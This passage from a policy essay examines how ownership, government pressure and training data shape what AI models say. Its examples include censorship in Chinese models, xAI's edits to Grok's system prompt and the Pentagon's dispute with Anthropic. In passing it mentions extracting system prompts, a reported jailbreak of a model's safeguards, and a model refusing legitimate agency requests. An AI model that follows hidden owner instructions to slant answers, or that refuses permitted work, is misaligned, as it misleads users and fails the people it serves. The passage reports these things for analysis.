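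Safeguards can also fail after lasting for decades. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting over the following two years. Trump had accused the national networks, NPR and PBS, of bias. Congress had long approved the money two years ahead to protect broadcasters from this kind of retaliation, but a simple majority in each house could cancel it. The United States had no licence fee to provide other funding, and Neff and Pickard had already described the country as lacking secure multiyear funding.

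The federal contribution to public media was small. Pressing Issues' *Public Media Isn’t Optional for Democracy* puts it at $1.60 per person a year and notes that rural stations depended on it most. Small donors and large foundations have since given more, according to Current's *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy*. Many stations survived because they had several sources of income, but donors are less likely to support a station in a poor rural area than one in a large city.

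In Italy, a new government brought the broadcaster's news closer to its own views, whereas the United States government withdrew money from broadcasters whose news it disliked. The American cut suggests that the networks were independent, since a broadcaster that already favoured the government would have had little to fear. But public bodies elsewhere will have noticed the cut, and the possibility of a similar one can make editors cautious without anyone giving an order.

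Europe has tried to make safeguards harder to remove. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, requires open appointment procedures and adequate, predictable funding for public broadcasters. Liberties' *Media Freedom Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless finds public media in the European Union under pressure from political interference and budget cuts. Freedom House has observed that the capture of a country's public media comes before a wider loss of freedom. This could mean that a captured broadcaster helps a government weaken other institutions, or just that the broadcaster is the easiest institution to capture.

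### What to expect of a state-owned AI developer

A state-owned AI developer will probably be about as independent as the other information providers its government owns. In an autocracy, its models will probably favour the government. In a democracy where the winner of an election can replace the developer's board, the Italian evidence suggests that the models' answers on politics would move towards each new government. Much of the change could be in what the models leave out. Some users would switch to another provider, but others would stay because they hadn't noticed the change.

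The evidence does not justify the same prediction for a country with secure funding, shared appointments and plenty of private competitors. Western Europe's public broadcasters operate under roughly these conditions, and neither Djankov and colleagues' television results nor Neff and Pickard's comparison shows that they make their countries less free. Anyone who proposes a state-owned developer should therefore have to specify its safeguards and how many votes in parliament it would take to remove them.

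Multiyear funding would be much harder to provide for a frontier developer than for a broadcaster. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic has to pay within a year is about $205 for every person in the United States. Germany spent about $142 of public money per person on its broadcasters, the most of the 33 countries that Neff and Pickard studied. Even if it charged its users, a state-owned developer would have to ask the government for large sums whenever it needed a new data centre, and ministers could attach conditions each time. A public developer that stayed behind the frontier would be easier to protect from this pressure.

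A model would also be harder to check for bias than a news programme. Every viewer of an evening bulletin sees the same thing, and researchers can time how long each politician speaks. A chatbot's answers can vary with a user's language, location or past conversations, so outside tests may miss what particular users see. The ownership figures also leave out government influence on private models through pressure on their developers and through state media in their training data.

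The media evidence is almost no help in judging safety. The central question in the case for public ownership is whether a state owner would test a dangerous model more carefully than a private owner would, and comparing newspapers cannot answer it.

The principle behind the rules for public broadcasters also applies only partly to AI developers. Journalists, courts and voters in democracies broadly agree that ministers should not tell a broadcaster what to report, but the public may want a minister to stop a state-owned developer from releasing a dangerous model. The developer's charter would have to permit orders about safety and forbid orders about political content. A government could try to disguise a political order as a safety order, for instance by claiming that answers about its own security failures would help an enemy.

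## Whether a model's answers follow its owner

If owners influence what AI models tell people, models from developers with different owners should give different answers. But a difference between two models' answers doesn't prove that ownership caused it. DeepSeek and OpenAI have different owners, and DeepSeek also operates under Chinese law, serves many Chinese customers and trains its models on a lot of Chinese text. Any of these could explain why its chatbot avoids talking about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The most useful studies change one of these factors and keep the others the same.

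### How a developer shapes the answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, so a developer influences it by choosing the text. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed websites known for disinformation and filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They reasoned that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so what Russians publish on those subjects mostly repeats the state's view.

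Human raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The developer writes the raters' instructions. Some developers also write a list of principles and have a model grade answers against it, as Anthropic does with Claude. Once people are using the model, the developer can add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to the start of every conversation. It can also run separate software that blocks certain questions or answers. The times in the table are approximate.

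| What the developer changes | How soon it affects users | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | With the next model, often months later | Little, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Instructions to raters | After more training, often weeks later | Almost nothing, unless a rater leaks them |
| Written principles | After more training, often weeks later | The text, if published, but not how strictly training applies it |
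| System prompt | Within minutes | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Filters | Within minutes or hours | Blocked answers, but not the rule behind them |

The quickest way for an owner to change a model's answers is to edit its system prompt or filters. People who download a model and run it themselves avoid both, so any slant that remains must come from training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 model evaded political questions in several languages, as did smaller models trained on its answers. DeepSeek therefore can't have relied on online filters alone.

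### The language of the question

Asking one model the same question in two languages keeps the owner, the law and the developer's choices the same. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. When a model judged the answers about China instead, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o's answers and 88% for Claude Opus's. Private American companies own both models, and the Chinese government doesn't regulate them.

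Waight and colleagues trace this to state media. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and almost 200,000 more from an app that teaches approved content, then searched for matches in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state's articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

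Chinese writers might also favour their government without being directed by the state. To test this, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model, on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on random Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model, but the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ChatGPT, because it used a small model and concentrated the articles at the end of training.

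The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, the less free the press was, the more the commercial models tended to favour the government in that language. This is only a correlation, though it fits the experiment. In some smaller languages, state media also make up much of the available training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts their share of web data as high as 17.8% in Uyghur. A government can thus use the media it controls to influence a developer it neither owns nor regulates.

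### The developer's country and customers

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared how 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Germany, described 3,991 political figures. The researchers asked each model to describe each person in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the description to the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of the person. They also tagged each person with terms such as "human rights" or "nationalisation" to average the resulting scores by political theme.

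American models answering in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. This comparison varies both language and country, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when only the language or only the region varied. Their method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is. However, each model graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the grading.

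Comparing developers in one country rules out national law as an explanation for differences between their models. Buyl and colleagues found that Google's Gemini described people associated with equality, inclusion and the environment more favorably than xAI's Grok did, while Grok described those associated with national sovereignty and central authority more favorably. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Elon Musk controls xAI but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so his politics can't explain why those two companies' models resembled Grok.

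In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to central planning, China and Russia, while Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for Chinese customers and Alibaba wanted to compete abroad. If so, the intended market affects a model's answers even when developers obey the same laws. However, they did not set out to identify causes, and the models they tested date from 2024.

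### China's content rules

China's rules for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens to the public. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Private companies such as DeepSeek have to comply, just as companies with state shareholders do.

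In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

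The Chinese models refused less often in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so language can't explain most of the refusals. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed greatly on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes weaker technology an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, since ChatGLM also came out of a university, and they don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

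Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the state's concerns in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models the same political requests, changing only whether each was set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-made models refused much more often when the request was set in China. General caution about politics would be unlikely to produce this difference.

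In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported the government. Chinese-made models were more likely to refuse requests that helped people organise, even for a peaceful pro-government rally. A company that only wanted to please patriotic customers would have no reason to refuse such a request, but a government that fears any gathering it didn't arrange would. This suggests that the refusals reflect the state's concerns rather than customers' preferences, though the experiment can't show whether those concerns entered the model through the law, the training data or an employee's caution. The Chinese-made models also refused some criticism that posed little risk of protest, perhaps because a developer risks a heavier penalty for allowing too much than for blocking too much.

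Refusal counts don't capture bias in the answers a model does give. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, yet Waight and colleagues found that its answers were far more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The US government has therefore measured the content of models' answers. By July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were putting standard questions to Chinese models in both languages, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). That September the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the OpenAI and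 Anthropic models did.

The absolute rates were lower than that ratio might suggest. DeepSeek V3.1 followed the party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI later used a larger set of questions to test a model from Moonshot AI, another private Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports scores of about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. These tests looked only for the Chinese government's narratives, so they can't show whether American models repeat Washington's. The commerce secretary also used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Pan and Xu's independent results still make the basic finding credible.

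Researchers disagree about how much protection English offers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin when tested with more than 100 prompts. Filters on the chatbots may explain part of the disagreement, since a test of the model alone would miss them. The effects also reach beyond questions about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* covers questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the Chinese government's messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.

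A model may refuse to criticise China because it avoids politics in general, not because it is censored. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual statements critical of China, and ten treated them much like other political statements. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of the statements about China but only 70% of the harmless statements used for comparison, so its refusals reflected general caution. The paper attributes part of the two Chinese developers' low scores to censorship.

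### A neutrality rule for federal purchases

The United States has no comparable law on what a chatbot may say about politics, but it has used its power as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that put truth first and are ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a developer broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the developer must pay for removing the model.

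A Chinese developer that breaks the content rules can lose the right to offer its service in China, while an American developer that ignores the order loses only its federal customers. But maintaining a separate version for the government costs money, so the order could also change the version the public uses.

The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma but gives no example from the political right. Buyl and colleagues had warned in 2024 that nobody can define ideological neutrality well enough to regulate it, and that rules demanding it would invite political abuse. They recommended making developers disclose the choices that affect a model's politics. The order leaves room for this, because a developer can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, written specifications and test results. The risk of abuse depends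 largely on whether officials ask for these documents or object to answers they dislike.

### Grok and its owner

Grok is the best-documented case of a private owner's influence over a model's answers. Musk controls xAI, Grok's developer. Grok answers users publicly on X, where Musk posts constantly, and he complains when he dislikes its answers. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead, a subject Musk often raises.

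The New York Times then put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. It found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. The developer, the law, the language and the customers stayed the same between versions, so the comparison shows what a developer's changes can do within weeks. It also suggests that Musk can't easily get exactly the answers he wants.

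Several incidents that year involved changes to Grok's instructions:

- In February, users found that the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without asking.
- In May, Grok kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had also promoted, in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and review future changes.
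- In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X.

Even if xAI's explanations are true, they show that a single employee could change what Grok told millions of people. Two of the three changes favoured Musk or his views. All three were crude, so journalists and users discovered them within days. A slight change in emphasis could have lasted much longer.

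Grok 4, released the same month, showed that a model may follow its owner's views without being told to. Users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model identified itself as xAI's product and so looked for the company's or Musk's views. The company changed the system prompt. A version reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025) instructs Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values" and lets it disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer.

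The best later measurement concerns Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. *What did Elon change?* (2025) notes that Grokipedia's entry on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, repeats an accusation Musk has made about Starmer's time as chief prosecutor. One entry could be a coincidence. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two.

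In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'. This looks like support for Musk's side, but politicians' voting records in Congress suggest something more complicated. If *x* is a politician's position on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), Koch and Posztos's estimates imply that

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227*x*.

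The biography of a conservative at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while that of a liberal at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. So Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' differences, possibly because the model writes about each of them as their supporters would. Koch and Posztos also checked 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without his money, a difference that chance could easily produce.

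That result is good evidence against special treatment for Musk's candidates, but weaker evidence against a tilt towards his general politics. A politician at the exact centre still moves 0.067 to the right. This shift could reflect Musk's views, or Grokipedia could be correcting a left lean in Wikipedia. The classifier also can't always distinguish a biography that praises a conservative position from one that describes it. Without biographies by other companies' models, Koch and Posztos can't tell whether the exaggeration is particular to xAI. Whatever its cause, the exaggeration can spread to other companies' products, because AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

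### State and private owners in one country

Grok shows that a private owner can change a model's answers, but none of these studies tests whether a state owner would change them more. A direct test would compare state-owned and private developers that face the same laws and serve the same customers. Russia has a suitable pair: the majority state-owned bank Sberbank makes GigaChat, and the privately owned Yandex makes YandexGPT. Buyl and colleagues included both models but reported their results mainly as part of a Russian group.

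Even a careful comparison of GigaChat with Yandex's model would be hard to interpret. If GigaChat favoured the Kremlin more, state ownership would be a plausible reason. If their answers were much the same, ownership might not matter, or the Russian government might have enough power over Yandex that it doesn't need to own it.

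## How a government steers a developer it does not own

A government can keep a story out of a newspaper it doesn't own by paying the newspaper, or by helping or threatening its owner's other businesses. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when this is worthwhile for the government and explains why several independent owners are harder to control than one.

### The price of silence

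In the model, voters decide whether to re-elect a government before they know whether it is good or bad. If it is bad, *n* media outlets may find proof. The outlets that print the proof equally share an audience worth *a* in total. The government can offer each outlet a benefit for staying silent. Each dollar of benefit that reaches an outlet costs the government *τ*, which is high where laws and courts make favours hard to deliver. Staying in office is worth *r* to the government.

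A single report is enough to inform every voter, so the government has to silence all the outlets. If five outlets printed the story, each would earn *a*/5. But an outlet that broke the story while the other four kept quiet would earn the whole of *a*, so each of them demands that much. Silence therefore costs *nτa* in total, and the government buys it if

*n* < *r*/(*τa*).

Suppose a story is worth $10 million, staying in office is worth $60 million, and the government spends $2 for every dollar that reaches a private outlet but only 50 cents for every dollar that reaches a state-owned one. These numbers are invented, and the cases that mix private and state-owned outlets extend the model, in which all outlets are identical.

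| Outlets | Cost of silence ($ million) | Does the government buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 private | 20 | Yes |
| 5 private | 100 | No |
| 3 private, 2 state-owned | 70 | No |
| 2 private, 3 state-owned | 55 | Yes |
| 5 state-owned | 25 | Yes |

Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest for a government to influence, because a minister can openly reward a state editor with a promotion or a bigger budget. They make an exception for state outlets whose governance makes them independent in practice, and they think the BBC is one. They expect private outlets with many small shareholders to be the hardest to influence. Outlets whose owners have other businesses are easier, because the government can help those businesses instead. For example, the carmaker Fiat controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers until 2003, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and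 subsidies for new cars.

The government can also save money when a story is hard to uncover. In a version of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, only the best-staffed outlets find such stories, so the government has to pay only those outlets.

Besley and Prat compared 88 countries, and the results fit the model. Where the state held at least 30% of the market among the top five newspapers, the president or prime minister had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse, at 3.7 compared with 2.4 on a scale of 0 to 6. They warn that these figures can't show cause and effect, since an autocrat who has ruled for decades has had time to acquire newspapers. The best evidence that buying the media's silence is expensive comes from Peru, where the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept records of his bribes.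 He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

### Advertising in Hungary

A government can also pay private owners legally, by advertising with them. Szeidl and Szucs studied this in Hungary in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (2021). A newspaper close to the government might attract more state advertising just because its readers suit the advertisers. To rule this out, they looked at sudden changes, such as when an outlet was sold or its owner fell out with the government. In a 2016 draft, they also compared advertising by state-owned and private firms. If a newspaper's share of state advertising fell from, say, 50% to 5% after its owner fell out with the government, while its share of private advertising stayed at 20%, a change in its readers could hardly explain the drop.

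The 2016 draft found that state-owned firms strongly favoured connected newspapers and billboards under right-wing governments but not under left-wing ones. A connected newspaper reported less corruption than an opposition newspaper, but the difference disappeared after its owner and the government publicly fell out. A 2017 draft by Szeidl and Szucs describes how a single investor had controlled the favoured media, and how favours stopped in both directions when the investor's relationship with the government broke down.

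A newspaper owner may support a government out of sincere agreement or in return for favours. Beliefs are unlikely to change overnight, so a sudden change in coverage under the same owner suggests that favours mattered. Szeidl and Szucs used such changes to separate the two motives and found that both were important. Statewatch's *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market* presents a study that compares three Hungarian governments from 2006 to 2017 and also calls state advertising a powerful tool of political favouritism. Much of the advertising money came from state-owned firms that had nothing to do with news, so state ownership elsewhere in the economy can help a government control media it doesn't own.

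### What carries over to AI

None of this research covers AI developers, so applying it to them takes some inference. If a government wanted to keep a scandal out of AI models' answers, it would have to win over every popular developer, because users could ask another model. More independent developers would make this harder, as is the case with newspapers. Keeping a dangerous capability in the newest models secret would be much easier, since only one or two developers might know about it.

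A government that wants a model to do something, such as search through citizens' messages, needs only one willing supplier. Competition between developers makes one easier to find, because the government can go to whichever objects least. If there were only one developer, its refusal would end the matter unless the government could force it to agree.

In Besley and Prat's model, governments can only offer benefits, but in practice they can also threaten. If the government can credibly threaten each outlet with a loss of *L*, the outlet will accept *a* − *L* to stay silent. In the example above, threatening each outlet with an $8 million loss reduces the cost of silencing five private outlets from $100 million to $20 million, and the government now buys their silence. This calculation leaves out the threat's cost to the government. The threat also reduces the cost of silence much less if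 a court is likely to block the punishment quickly.

### The levers

Soft nationalisation means growing government control of private developers through contracts, orders, licences and shareholdings, without full ownership. The table lists the main tools in the United States other than shareholdings.

| Lever | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buy only from developers that accept its terms | A developer can give up the sale |
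| Emergency production powers | Require firms to put its orders first, under the Defense Production Act of 1950 | It is unclear whether this would override a developer's limits on use |
| Export controls | Forbid foreign access to a model | Courts have little power to review such orders |
| Security designations | Exclude a supplier from government contracts and contractors' work | Courts can review them, but often after the damage |
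| Release approvals | Test a model before release and press for changes | Developers take part voluntarily |

These levers can reinforce one another. A developer that depends on export permission may accept contract terms it would otherwise refuse. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that control will grow in stages. The government would first demand information about models and data centres, then set conditions on training and release, and eventually build developers into its military and intelligence work. The article predicts an outright takeover only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs, because buying the developers would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution.

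The US government began by demanding information from developers. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. An order like this helps officials decide when to use stronger measures, though it gives them no authority over a model's release.

China's government has less need to own its developers because it has more ways to steer them. The Cairo Review lists security reviews, data rules, model registration, contracts with state-owned firms, access to computing power and informal guidance through the Communist Party. According to the Cairo Review, a takeover could drive away the researchers and slow the work that make a developer useful. If so, the best Chinese developers may stay private for a long time without becoming independent of the state.

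### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

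In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. It argued that existing laws were not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

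On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain and bar anyone connected with the department from working with it. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said he had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of these uses, but the department could still use other suppliers' AI for them.

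On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

The ban on contractors was the most serious threat to Anthropic. Government contracts provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so it could afford to lose them. But the company told a court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing, are defence contractors too. The government's influence over Anthropic's major customers and suppliers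 let it threaten much more of the company's business than its own contracts provided.

### The government's case and its critics

The Pentagon argues that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says the military can't plan properly when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An elected government is also more accountable to voters than a company's directors are. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies.

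The Pentagon had some reason to worry about Claude's training as well as the contract. A developer can train a model to refuse requests, and the evidence in the previous section shows that outsiders have difficulty detecting what training has done. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was not using the version made for government, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly.

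Critics regard the designation as punishment for disagreeing in public. They point out that Hegseth threatened to call Anthropic both essential to national security and a danger to it. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and told it the two sides were very close to an agreement. The department could have just ended its contracts with Anthropic, but Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that it turned to a rarely used security law instead.

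### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction, then ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law. The government's only written justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, which it produced after taking two of them. The memo relied on Anthropic having access to Claude once it was inside a military system, but the government later accepted that the company had none.

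Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers and did not order it to buy from Anthropic, but objected to the much broader penalties.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority thought Claude's training could limit military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model after delivery. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were probably noble, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US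 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of danger the law describes.

This broad reading could apply to any frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The difference in wording also doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the government made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy. Both findings can stand because the courts were reviewing different actions, but the evidence was largely the same.

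For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. In October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

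The litigation shows that American courts can restrain a government that punishes a developer. A developer in China would have little hope of a similar ruling. Even in the United States, though, protection was slow and incomplete. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it gave more weight to military judgment during an active conflict than to one company's finances. It later excused the Pentagon for skipping the legally required notice before the designation, because it found that the omission had not changed the outcome. A smaller developer might have given in before either court ruled.

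Congress played little part. The supply-chain laws require the Pentagon to notify congressional committees, but the committees can't cancel a designation without new legislation.

### The June order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before release. Officials would test them in secret and keep the results confidential. The order rejected compulsory licensing, but according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives came to believe the government expected early access and regular consultation before a major release.

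A developer may cooperate with a voluntary scheme because refusing looks dangerous. Suppose early access delays a release by a month and costs the developer $500 million, while refusing would raise the chance of a $3 billion shutdown from 5% to 30%. Refusing would then add $750 million in expected losses, more than the delay costs, so the developer cooperates. These figures are invented, but events that month gave developers reason to make this kind of calculation.

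The Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5, which was for the public, and Mythos 5, which was for selected users. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. US export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have no safer choice. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

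The government said its concern was safety. According to Anthropic, officials believed they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from a false alarm, although it also builds its own models. A model that can find weaknesses in software at scale also poses a risk to outsiders, and the case for public ownership rests on that kind of risk.

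Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions, and that the government had given it no evidence or details. Outsiders can't judge who was right while the details remain secret or disputed. The Cairo Review's main criticism is that nobody had clear authority to settle the disagreement, so officials, intelligence agencies, a cloud company and the developer improvised.

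Courts offered less protection here than in the dispute with the Pentagon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. Congress did not have to approve the restrictions either. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off every customer's access to a model before a court could hear a complaint, without owning a share in the company.

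Using this power often could weaken it. The Cairo Review warns that customers who fear sudden interruptions may switch to models they can download and run themselves, many of them Chinese. The US government has much less control over these models.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for advanced AI, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The following week he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

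An outside auditor could catch problems that a company would prefer to ignore, and the accord applies the same promises to companies with very different politics. That makes it less open to abuse than an order aimed at one company. But Congress did not vote on the accord, and its promises create no legal duty that a court could enforce. A court would also have little to review if an official privately used the accord to press for something else. Mint reported that week that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, was investigating Anthropic and other AI companies, giving them another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

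### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share sale that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It cites the February order to federal agencies, the supply-chain designation and the June export restrictions, and says that similar actions could happen again.

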